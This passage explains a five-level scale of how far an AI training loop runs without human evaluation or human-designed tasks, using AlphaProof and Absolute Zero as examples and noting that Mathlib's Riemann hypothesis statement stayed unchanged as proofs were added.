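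- L0: people judge individual answers.
- L1: people supply a method of evaluation that the loop can reuse.
- L2: the loop obtains rewards without relying on human evaluation.
- L3: the loop also produces its own tasks or environments, without people continuing to design them.
- L4: the model, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together. Yang and colleagues describe this level as an ideal.

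By these descriptions, AlphaProof's main training seems to belong at L2, because Lean checked the proofs but most of the problems came from people. Absolute Zero is closer to L3 because the model also wrote its own tasks, although people designed its programming language and its three task types. A system can move up the levels while using the same human rules, because the levels count the work that people have to keep doing, and people need to write a rule only once. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes up a few lines, and nobody had to add to it when 17 million lines of proof arrived.
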